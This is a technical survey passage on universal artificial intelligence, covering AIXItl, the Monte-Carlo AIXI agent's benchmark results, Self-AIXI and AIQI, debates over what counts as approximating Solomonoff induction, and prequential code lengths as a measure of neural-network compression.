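No program can compute a policy's expected reward under the mixture, but if rewards are never negative, a program can compute increasing lower bounds on it, as it can for M. A policy can therefore simulate some environments, add up the weighted rewards and output the total as its claimed value, which provably does not exceed its true expected reward. Hutter shows that with enough time, provably valid claimed values can come as close as we like to the value of AIXI's policy.

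By the optimality theorem, AIXItl's claim after any history is at least as high as that of any policy that is at most l bits long, uses at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most l_P bits.

Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 100, there are up to about 1.3 × 10^30 policies. If each runs for one second, a single processor needs about 4 × 10^22 years for one cycle, which is almost three trillion times the age of the universe. Yet a hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text, probably too short for a useful policy on any ordinary machine. The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and a proof is typically much longer than the policy it is about. With 1,000-bit proofs, the search takes about 10^307 steps before the first action.

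### What the proof requirement excludes

The theorem compares the rewards that policies can justify claiming, not the rewards they would earn. Suppose one policy would earn 90 but can justify a claim of only 10 within its time limit, while another would earn 20 and can justify 15. AIXItl follows the second. Hutter concedes that there may be policies that act well but take unreasonably long to justify their actions. He doubts that good actions and some form of justification can ever be completely separated in complex policies, but the justification might not translate into a bound on expected reward. A trained neural network could easily be such a policy, since training can make it act well without providing any proof of how well.

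The requirement also excludes policies that never overrate themselves but have no proof of this, or only a long one. A policy can avoid exclusion by checking its claim in every cycle and claiming zero if the check fails. This makes it easy to prove that the policy never overrates itself, but AIXItl will ignore the policy whenever the policy cannot finish the check.

Another difficulty is that AIXItl may switch policies in any cycle, so a policy has to continue from situations that other policies created. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. A policy that does well only when it has controlled the agent from the start may therefore never do well within AIXItl.

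### Replacing both halves of AIXI

Hutter thought that AIXItl could be implemented directly, at best, in toy environments. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) instead replaced AIXI's mixture with CTW and its exhaustive planning with random sampling.

Their agent writes each action, observation and reward as bits. The trees use the action bits as context but do not learn to predict them, because the agent chooses them. Each bit of the percept (the observation and reward) has its own context tree, which keeps the statistics for reward bits separate from those for observation bits. The sum over trees is still exact. If trees of the chosen depth can describe the environment, the total squared error of the predictions grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles.

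Exact planning is out of the question even with this model. With four actions and 24-bit percepts, looking four cycles ahead involves about 2^104 combinations. The planner, called ρUCT, simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures instead. In each simulation, it chooses an action, draws a random percept from the model, and continues until it reaches the horizon. In situations it has simulated before, it chooses the action with the highest value of

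average reward + C · √(ln N / n)

where N counts its visits to the situation, n counts how often it has tried the action there, and the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let C be 1, and suppose that one action has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials and another 0.5 over four. Their scores are 0.82 and 1.58, so the next simulation tries the second. In a new situation, the planner adds it to its search tree and chooses random actions from there to the horizon. It then updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

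During a simulation, the context trees learn from the imagined percepts, and the program undoes these updates afterwards. The agent's plans therefore take account of what it would learn, as AIXI's do, but only if the knowledge would increase its reward within the horizon. To compensate, Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random with a probability that starts close to one and shrinks over time.

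### Results on small problems

They tested the agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. In the tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can open a door, or take a small penalty to listen for the tiger and hear the correct door 85% of the time. In the extended version, it starts in a chair, must stand up before it can open a door, and can hear the tiger only while seated. Another of the problems, Kuhn poker, is a two-player game with three cards.

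The table gives the experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play, and its average reward per cycle. The last column is for a simpler planner with the same model and number of simulations. This planner compares the possible first actions by assuming that all later actions are random.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Reward | Reward with simpler planner |
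|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

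The best possible average score in Kuhn poker, against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, is 1/18 per round, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent's rock wins, and then play paper. This earns an average of 0.25 points per round, which the agent matched. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) scored an earlier version of the agent as a fraction of the optimal reward. That version also converged to the optimum wherever they knew what it was.

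The agent did at least as well on every problem as two competing algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Its search took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per action on a workstation of the time. However, it practiced for five million cycles, which is a lot for a game with three cards. In tic-tac-toe, the agent's main difficulty was learning not to play on an occupied square. A context tree has to learn this separately for many positions, rather than as one rule the way a person does.

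### Pac-Man

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent cannot see the maze. Each cycle, it receives 16 bits that encode adjacent walls, the ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. Reward rose with experience and with the number of simulations. The game has about 10^60 underlying states and nobody knows the optimal score, so the results don't show how close the agent came to it.

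Veness and colleagues saw the trained agent avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts as it played. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, though their list of rewards includes none for catching a ghost. It also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

The agent's short memory may explain its erratic behaviour. An action, observation and reward take 26 bits in this game, and the context trees were 96 bits deep, so the model's predictions were based on fewer than four past cycles. That history was too short to contain the layout of a 17 × 17 maze or even to show which end of a long corridor the agent had come from.

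### Which approximation limited the agent

Sampling error was the easiest to reduce. As the number of simulations grows, ρUCT's estimates converge to the values that an exhaustive search would give for the same model and horizon. About 1,000 simulations were enough for good results on most of the small problems. The simpler planner nearly matched the full one on six of the eight. It failed badly only on the extended tiger problem, which requires several actions in the right order.

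For each problem, Veness and colleagues chose a planning horizon between two and twelve cycles. This was long enough for near-optimal play on the small problems, but only with random exploration. They call full Bayesian exploration intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small. Random exploration is dangerous in environments where a mistake can be permanent, and their argument that the agent approaches optimal long-run reward assumes that it can always recover from mistakes.

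The model class was the main limitation, as they acknowledged in 2010. The agent does poorly when no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and it needs an impractical amount of experience when only a very large tree does. They thought it was unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. More simulations would not help, because they would only give more precise estimates of what a poor model predicts. In Pac-Man, however, planning was also a serious obstacle, and it would have been hard even with a perfect model.

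One response, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), is to replace the most recent bits in the trees' contexts with answers to logical questions about the history. The answer to a question such as "has the agent been here before?" could give the model a longer memory without a deeper tree, but someone has to supply suitable questions.

### Agents that predict themselves

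Most later work on AIXI has been theoretical. In 2017, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, noted a lack of empirical work on this family of agents. Since then, a central aim has been to replace the search through future actions with learning.

In 2023, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. The agent has one mixture over environments and another over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. To evaluate an action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, which may be better than the one it predicted. Its predictions then adjust to the improved behaviour, which leads to new estimates and further improvement. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions.

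*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the proof requires the mixture over policies to include Self-AIXI's own policy. This grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet because the mixture itself defines that policy. A mixture over all computable policies makes the agent that uses it uncomputable, so the mixture does not include the agent's policy. That paper and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that consult the device. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn an accurate model of its environment.

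Kim and Lee also do without a model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the total reward over the next H cycles for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. The mixture learns from the rewards that followed earlier actions, but the total for a recent action is not yet known. AIQI therefore records totals only at intervals of at least H cycles. If H is 10, then in cycle 100 it can use the totals for the periods that began in cycles 90, 80, 70 and so on, and it keeps separate predictors for the cycles in between.

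Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it never acts at random. They also prove a similar result for Self-AIXI without some of the assumptions in the 2023 proof. But AIQI has its own grain-of-truth condition: its mixture must contain the true probabilities of the rewards that its behaviour produces. The known way to ensure this for a broad class of environments again uses a reflective oracle. Kim and Lee also ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI. Any version that runs on a real computer has to use a smaller class of predictors, and the theorem applies to it only if that class contains one that gives the true reward probabilities.

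## What a predictor must do to count as an approximation

Researchers have described truncated priors, speed priors, context trees and language models as approximations to Solomonoff induction. These predictors have little in common, and "approximation" can mean at least three different things when applied to them.

### Three senses of the word

In one sense, a method can count as an approximation to M if its output converges to M's as its limits on time and program length increase. The truncated prior meets this condition. But convergence is a property of an infinite sequence of predictors, and it does not bound the error of the particular predictor someone runs.

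Approximation can also mean a small average gap in log loss. The gap is the predictor's log loss minus the mixture's, averaged over sequences generated by sources drawn at random according to the mixture's weights. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the mixture to the predictor, written η below. It is never negative, because no predictor does better than the mixture on average on these sequences. Unlike convergence, it applies to a single finished predictor, such as a trained network.

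Finally, approximating Solomonoff induction can mean sharing its preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights favour functions that a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated passages, can describe briefly. He points out that this sense is too easy to satisfy. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable sequences, so every predictor favours sequences that are simple in its own code. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that Lempel–Ziv compressors detect repetition without searching for programs. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but the digits lack the repetition that a Lempel–Ziv compressor needs to describe them briefly.

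A predictor can count as an approximation in one sense but not in another. The truncated prior converges to M, but at every stage it gives probability zero to some sequences that have positive probability under M, so its average gap is infinite. CTW gives more weight to trees with shorter descriptions, but on the binary counter its loss relative to M grows by about one bit per symbol.

### Sterkenburg's objection

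Sterkenburg argues that calling a predictor an approximation to M tells us nothing about it. His argument has three premises:

1. To define a bounded version of M, one chooses a universal machine and finite limits on program length and running time.
2. The theory allows any universal machine, because M's guarantees hold for all of them.
3. For any computable predictor, there is a universal machine and a set of limits for which the bounded version of M is that predictor.

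It follows that every computable predictor is a bounded version of M.

The third premise is surprising, but an example shows why it holds. Suppose a perverse predictor always gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever bit has been rarer so far. We can build a machine that checks the start of its program. If the program starts with a 0, the machine uses the rest as coin flips to generate a sequence with the perverse predictor's probabilities. If it starts with a million 1s, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. Any other program prints nothing. This machine is universal because every ordinary program runs on it with a million extra bits at the front. But if the limit on program length is below a million bits, only the perverse predictor contributes to the sum, and the bounded version of M makes the same forecasts as that predictor, apart from rounding.

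Sterkenburg argues that describing machine learning as "progress towards Solomonoff induction" is uninformative, because the description would fit whatever methods the field had produced. Researchers advised to approximate M also wouldn't know which universal machine to choose or which of two finite approximations is better. He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to study which assumptions their methods rely on and what data those assumptions suit.

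### A proof that would work for any predictor

The objection applies to Wan and Mei (2025). In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, they claim that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. For each text x, they construct programs that contain the model's weights, a copy of x compressed with the model, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. They then move the weights into the universal machine, on the grounds that the weights are fixed after training. What remains of each program is mostly the compressed text, whose length is about the model's log loss on x. Summing 2^(−program length) over these programs gives a quantity M̄(x), whose rescaled forecasts are the language model's.

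The same steps would work for Laplace's rule or the perverse predictor, since they use only the fact that the language model assigns probabilities. Wan and Mei show that M̄(x) is at most M(x) and that it rises as the model's log loss falls. But this only guarantees that M predicts nearly as well as the model, which already follows from dominance. To show that the model predicts nearly as well as M, they would need a bound in the other direction. Instead, they assume that M̄ is close to M. Zenil and colleagues note that a rising lower bound on M need not converge to M.

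Moving the weights into the machine also leaves them out of the program length. Programs for an ordinary machine would have to contain the weights, which adds about 16 billion bits for the billion-weight model in the earlier example.

### Neth's dilemma

Two common objections to Solomonoff induction are that M depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that M is uncomputable. Defenders answer that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate and that programs can approximate M. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argued in 2023 that these two answers are incompatible.

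The first answer relies on dominance. When a computable source generates the data, dominance makes every version of M converge to the true probabilities with probability one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, notes that this holds "even for terrible choices" of machine.

Computable approximations lose this property. By Putnam's argument, each one gives some infinite computable sequence a probability of zero, and another approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. Suppose that, within the limits, machine A has a program for 010101… and machine B has only programs that flip coins. A's approximation soon predicts every bit of that sequence almost perfectly, while B's gives each bit a probability of 1/2 forever.

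Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would mean agreeing in advance on which computable patterns to ignore, and M was meant to avoid such assumptions. The choice of machine therefore matters more for a computable predictor than for M itself.

### Natural machines and advance commitments

Perhaps only natural machines should count. Rathmanner and Hutter call a machine natural if it has no extreme biases built in, and they suggest requiring a short interpreter for it on some machine that everyone accepts. This would exclude a machine that contains a billion trained weights, but not the machine built around the perverse predictor, because that machine takes only a few lines to describe on an ordinary computer. To exclude it, we must also require a short interpreter for the accepted machine on the candidate machine, since the perverse machine needs a million extra bits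 to run ordinary programs.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) objects that both requirements only move the choice to the machine that everyone is supposed to accept. It also describes Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to do without such a machine. He imagined universal machines simulating one another, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the interpreters. He looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

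Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) defines a predictor that puts weights on all universal machines and updates the weights as it sees data. Young proves that the result is always an ordinary Solomonoff prior for some machine, so one still has to choose the weights. Solomonoff did not want to eliminate the choice. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information.

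A more modest reply is that the machine need not be uniquely correct, as long as researchers fix it and the limits before examining the predictor. Sterkenburg's third premise depends on being free to fit the machine to the predictor afterwards. Without that freedom, most predictors are not close to the chosen version of M, so the claim that a particular network is close can be false. Sterkenburg could still say that the chosen machine is just another inductive bias that needs its own defence. That seems right, but it is an objection to calling the target ideal, not to saying that a network approximates it.

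### Measuring regret

Once the target is fixed, researchers can measure how far a predictor falls short of it. Zenil and colleagues, who favour a rival method based on enumerating small programs, tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They started from 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a pattern, and others compute each digit from the previous one or two. Each program has a code length between 3.6 and 20.4 bits, and a computer can evaluate the mixture over the whole list exactly. When they gave the KT estimator a weight of 0.1 in such a mixture, dominance limited the mixture's regret against the estimator to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

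Every language model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best trailed KT by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. However, M might also exceed the limit, because dominance bounds M's regret against KT only by the length of a program for KT, which is probably much more than 3.32 bits on any ordinary machine. The largest gaps are more informative, because giving the three digits equal probabilities would give a total loss of only 38 bits. The worst model must therefore have put high probability on wrong digits.

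Longer sequences help distinguish a large but constant gap from one that keeps growing. Over 256 digits, three models settled at about 7 to 13 bits behind KT, while three others kept falling further behind. But the test excludes probability a model puts on tokens other than the three digits, and the three models that settled put the most probability on those other tokens. The way the test presents the digits may therefore account for part of the difference.

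### What a small average gap guarantees

Li and Teng (2026) ask in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds when a predictor has a small average gap. They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs and say they checked all of them. The two main arguments are short enough to go through here.

Let ξ be the mixture, let w be the weight of a source μ, and let ρ be a predictor whose average gap is at most η bits. Write S(μ, ρ) for ρ's expected total squared error on μ, as in Solomonoff's theorem. If we average over sources according to their weights, then

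average of [S(μ, ρ) − S(μ, ξ)] ≤ η ln 2

At each step, ξ's forecast is the weighted average of the sources' forecasts. Moving a point away from the average of a set of numbers increases its mean squared distance from them by exactly the square of the distance moved. Replacing ξ with ρ therefore adds the squared difference between their forecasts to the mean squared error. The expected sum of these squared differences is at most η ln 2, so with η = 1 the total extra squared error is at most about 0.69 on average, however long the sequences are.

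The guarantee for a single source is much weaker:

expected regret of ρ against μ ≤ (e/(e − 1)) · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

Suppose η = 1 and w = 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The mixture's regret is at most 20 bits, but the bound for ρ is 1.58 × (20 + 1,048,576), or about 1.7 million bits. Because the source has so little weight, a loss of a million bits on it raises the average by only about one bit.

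Li and Teng construct a predictor ρ that fails after a rare prefix, which shows that such losses can occur. The source prints one fixed sequence, and the mixture gives some beginning of that sequence a small probability q. ρ copies the mixture everywhere except at the next N steps of the sequence, where it gives each bit a probability of 1/2. Each changed forecast adds at most one bit of loss, and data drawn from the mixture reach it with probability at most q, so the average gap is at most qN. But when this source generates the data, ρ reaches all N changed forecasts. If q = 2^(−20) and the average gap may be up to one bit, N can be 1,048,576, and ρ loses one bit at each of those steps.

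For the universal mixture, infinitely many sources provably have a prefix whose probability q is within a constant factor of w. Each source in one such family prints m ones, a zero, m bits with no short description, and then zeros forever. The damage can therefore be of order η · 2^(K(μ)). A 20-bit program is very short, and for a source with a weight of 2^(−100), the bound is about 2 × 10^30 bits.

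A small η cannot rule out this failure even when sequences are short. In the 2^(−20) example, guessing on the next 1,000 bits would add less than 0.001 bits to the average gap. If the training data consisted of a million sequences drawn from the mixture, only about one would come from this source. The construction doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way, since a network may do well on a rare source that resembles common ones.

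No computable predictor can have a finite gap to the universal mixture over endless sequences. By the single-source bound, a finite gap would make the predictor's total error finite on every computable source, which Putnam showed to be impossible. For any fixed computable predictor, η therefore grows without limit as the sequences get longer, so a claim about η has to specify their length.

A learner trained on finite data may give probability zero to something it has never seen, which makes its expected KL gap infinite. Li and Teng obtain a finite guarantee by measuring the gap in squared error instead. Their guarantee includes a sampling term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. For the universal mixture and 100-bit sequences, the term would start to shrink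 noticeably only after more than 10^59 training sequences.

### Changing the data or the machine

Most users care about neither the average over all sources nor the worst single one. Suppose that the test data give each source at most C times its training weight. Li and Teng prove that ρ's average squared error exceeds that of the best mixture for the test data by at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))²

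If a family of tasks has 1% of the training weight but makes up the whole test, then C = 100, and with η = 1 the bound is about 110. Raising the family's share of training to 10% lowers the bound to about 17 if η stays the same, which is a reason to train more on important but rare tasks. Another remedy is to train on the square of the log loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. The term η/w then becomes √(η/w), although η now measures a gap in squared log loss.

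Changing the reference machine also changes the weights. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c: a factor of 2^c from the lengths and another from rescaling the weights to sum to one. The excess error is then at most of order c + 4^c · η. For the exact mixture, η is zero, so the bound is of order c. For an approximation, η is multiplied by about a million when c = 10 and by about 10^602 when c = 1,000. These are upper bounds, but they illustrate Neth's point that approximation undermines the usual reason for ignoring the choice of machine.

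### A test for claims of approximation

A claim that a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction should be able to pass the following test:

1. Name the reference machine and the limits before examining the predictor. If the machine has anything unusual built in, count its description as part of every program.
2. State which data the mixture has seen. Young points out that M predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model has already learned from a large dataset. Joining the dataset into one sequence may add information through its order, for instance if someone has sorted it.
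3. Report the gap in log loss at several lengths, both on average and on individual sources with low weights. Nobody can compute M's loss, but on a sequence with a known program, it is at most about the length of that program.
4. Include sequences that ordinary compressors find equally hard but whose shortest known programs differ in length, as Zenil and colleagues recommend. In one of their experiments, CTW predicted the next bit much better than a transformer did, but was no better at recovering the rule behind the data.
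5. Check that simple predictors such as Laplace's rule fail.

Wan and Mei's argument fails at the first step because their machine contains the trained weights. Context tree weighting (CTW) matches the mixture over context trees exactly, but it fails the third step as an approximation to M because its gap on the binary counter keeps growing.

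## Measuring how much a neural network has compressed its data

A network with enough weights can memorise its training data, so a low loss on that data does not show that it has found a pattern. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and the receiver wants the labels. Without a model, sending each label takes log₂ 10 bits, or about 199,000 bits for the whole set. A network that has memorised the labels reduces this almost to nothing, but the receiver also needs the network's weights, and a million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits. A fair measure of compression therefore has to account for the weights in some way.

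### Sending the weights

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, one chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to encode the data D with its help. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, point out that this is the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis given the data, if each hypothesis has a prior probability of 2^(−L(H)). Solomonoff's M uses similar weights but adds up the contributions of all programs instead of keeping the best one.

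The most direct way to apply the principle to a network is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the trained weights and then the labels, encoded with the network's probabilities. For small datasets, the weights at 32 bits each take up far more space than the labels. Removing many weights and rounding the rest, as engineers do to fit networks on phones, makes the file 20 or 30 times smaller, but still larger than the list of labels. A more drastic method starts from random weights and trains the network only along a few random directions. The receiver can recreate the starting point and the directions from a random seed, so the sender transmits only the distance moved along each direction. On MNIST, 290 of these distances, or 9,280 bits, are enough for 90% accuracy.

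A variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. The two sides agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others. The expected cost is

KL(β ‖ α) + the average log loss of networks drawn from β

If the prior for a weight is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β is a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight takes about 2.6 bits instead of 32. A weight that makes no difference can keep its prior distribution and adds no bits. The sender still has to transmit one exact set of weights, which it picks at random from β using the bits of another message as the source of randomness. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, it can work out β and recover those bits, so they do not count towards the total.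 This is known as the bits-back argument.

### The area under the loss curve

With a prequential code, the sender never transmits the weights. The two sides agree on a training program, including its random seed, and proceed as follows:

1. The untrained network assigns probabilities to the possible values of the first label, and the sender encodes the actual label with them. This costs the network's log loss on that label.
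2. The receiver decodes the label, and both sides train their copies of the network on it. The copies stay identical because the program and the data are the same.
3. They repeat the process with the next label, using the updated network.

The total code length is the sum of the losses on new items, or the area under a plot of the loss against the number of items seen so far. It is a valid code length because the predictions multiply to give a probability for the whole set of labels, and these probabilities sum to one over all possible sets. Arithmetic coding can therefore produce a file of almost exactly this length. The same holds for any method of prediction. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) lists the Bayesian mixture as one example, so the total log losses of CTW and M are prequential code lengths too.

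Memorising an item doesn't reduce this code length, because the network has to predict each label before training on it. The high losses early in training account for the information in the weights.

Suppose the loss on item n is 1 + 4/√n bits. Since the sum of 1/√n over the first N items is about 2√N, encoding a million items takes about 1,008,000 bits. A predictor that started with the limiting loss of one bit per item would need 1,000,000 bits, so learning adds about 8,000 bits, half of them in the first quarter of the data.

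By the end, the loss has dropped to 1.004 bits. If the finished network did equally well on every item, a receiver who already had it would need only 1,004,000 bits. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) interpret this kind of difference, here about 4,000 bits, as the information the weights contain about the data. The figure would be the same if the network had a billion 16-bit weights, which take 16 billion bits to store.

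### The first measurements

Blier and Ollivier compared the three kinds of code on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) credits them with pioneering the prequential code for networks of modern size. The table shows the code length for the labels in thousands of bits, with the accuracy on separate test images in brackets. The two-part figures include only the weights, so the full code is longer.

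| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 (10%) | 166 (10%) |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | Over 8,600 (98.4%) | Over 428,000 (92.9%) |
| Two-part, compressed weights | Over 400 (98.4%) | Over 14,000 (93.3%) |
| Two-part, random directions | Over 9.3 (90%) | Over 92.8 (70%) |
| Variational | 22.2 (98.2%) | 89.0 (66.5%) |
| Prequential | 4.1 (99.5%) | 45.3 (93.3%) |

The paper also gives a slightly different variational result for MNIST, 24.1 thousand bits with 95.5% accuracy. The prequential code is at least five times shorter than either variational result. It uses 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3 without a model, and the networks that produce it also classify well. The best variational code came from small networks with poorer accuracy, so someone using only variational codes might have concluded that the networks that predict best do not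 compress their data.

Classical statistics gave no reason to expect this difference. If the data come from a model with d adjustable parameters, and certain other conditions hold, all three codes are about (d/2) · log₂ n bits longer than the true model's code after n items. For a million weights and 50,000 labels, this would be nearly eight million bits. Large networks do not meet the conditions, and training methods that prevent overfitting keep their losses low on the early items. Blier and Ollivier left open why the variational code compressed so poorly. The distributions they used for β may have been too simple, or training may not have found the best one. Even exact Bayesian averaging over the weights might give a long code.

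They also tested whether the measure detects memorisation. Ordinary training can fit random labels perfectly, but when they trained a network to minimise the variational code length on random MNIST labels, the code ended up as long as one that used no model, and the weights contained no information. With the real labels, the code was much shorter, and about half of it described the weights.

A large network may predict worse than chance after only a few examples, which lengthens the prequential code. On CIFAR-10, the best network's loss on new labels fell below the cost of encoding them without a model after 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't fall below the no-model total until 5,000. Switching between models as the data accumulate reduces this delay, as it does in context tree switching.

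### Better training gives shorter codes

Retraining a network after every item would take far too long, so Blier and Ollivier retrained only at certain points and used the same network for all the items in between. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) instead trained one network continuously, mixing old examples with new ones. To avoid keeping a huge dataset in memory, their program uses several readers, each reading from a different place on disk. After t items, each reader jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which makes every old item about equally likely to come up again. After scoring each new batch and before training on it, the program also uses the batch to adjust how confident the network's predictions are.

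The table converts their results from natural-logarithm units into thousands of bits.

| Dataset | Earlier result | Bornschein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| ImageNet | 4,790 | 2,780 |

The networks are the same as before or similar, so most of the improvement comes from how they were trained. The amount of computation is of the same order as for an ordinary training run. With continuous training, however, a network that began on a small part of the data often ends up slightly less accurate than one trained from scratch on all of it. On CIFAR-100, retraining from scratch gave shorter codes when a very large amount of computation was available.

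The prequential code includes early losses, so its length can reflect differences between networks that disappear by the end of training. Bornschein and colleagues made images by overlaying three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, with the red digit as the label. After 100,000 examples, a network that saw only the red channel and one that saw all three were about equally accurate on new images. But the red-only network's code was about 430 bits shorter, mostly because the other network took longer to learn to ignore the green and blue digits. Extra weights did not lengthen the code in this way in their tests. On ImageNet, a network with 101 layers did better than smaller ones from the start, and making a CIFAR-100 network narrower increased its loss at every stage.

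### What a short code proves

A prequential code is a description of the data, so its length gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. The description also has to include the training program T. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write the bound as

K(D) ≤ prequential code length + K(T)

up to a constant. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, D stands for the labels alone, and K is the length of the shortest program that prints them when given the images. The bound says nothing about how well the network could compress the images themselves.

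*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) lists what T must specify, including the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings, and any rule for altering the training images. The settings take few bits to send. Bornschein and colleagues tried up to 250 random combinations of settings for each method, so identifying the best one takes at most eight bits.

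Elmoznino and colleagues treat K(T) as close to zero for simple learning algorithms, but this is doubtful for small datasets. The best code for the MNIST labels is about 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is probably shorter than the shortest program for a convolutional network and its training. It is safer to claim that the network compresses the labels, since the code saves 196,000 bits and the program only has to be shorter than about 24 kilobytes. If the network has already been trained on other data, T includes all its weights, which matters a great deal when language models are used as compressors.

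The bound does not show that the code is close to the shortest possible. Between 2018 and 2022 the best known code for the CIFAR-10 labels became 30% shorter, though the labels' Kolmogorov complexity had not changed. Neither the 2018 figure nor the 2022 figure indicates how much shorter a code could be. The cipher stream with a 128-bit key is an extreme case. If the cipher is secure, any feasible network's code for the stream is about 100 times as long as a program that prints it.

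Researchers can measure how much longer a code is than the best one only if they know the source of the data. Blier and Ollivier point out that random labels almost certainly have no code much shorter than a plain list of them. Nobody has a comparable lower bound for the labels of real photographs.

### Predicting which pattern a network learns

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses code lengths to explain what networks learn. It treats a network as choosing between rules by their two-part code length. With N examples, this is the length of the rule itself plus N times its excess loss per example.

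Suppose a network has to identify water birds. The rule "water in the background" takes 100 bits and has an excess loss of 0.5 bits per image, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 5,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.1 bits per image. The background rule gives the shorter total code for fewer than 12,250 images, and the shape rule does for more. A third rule might use the location of each photograph and which birds are common there. It would take still more bits but predict slightly better, so with enough data it would give the shortest total code, and the network might then fail on photographs from a new place. More data can therefore make a network either more or less reliable on unfamiliar images.

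Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. They estimated each rule's length with a prequential code and report that the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another as the theory predicted. The task was artificial and involved only a few competing rules, so the result does not show whether ordinary training favours short programs in general.

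### In-context learning as a prequential code

Elmoznino and colleagues apply the prequential code to in-context learning, in which a network's predictions improve from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A transformer's losses on successive examples in a sequence add up to a prequential code length. The fixed weights act as the learning algorithm, and the activations hold the model inferred so far. Training on sequences from many tasks therefore minimises the average prequential code length over those tasks.

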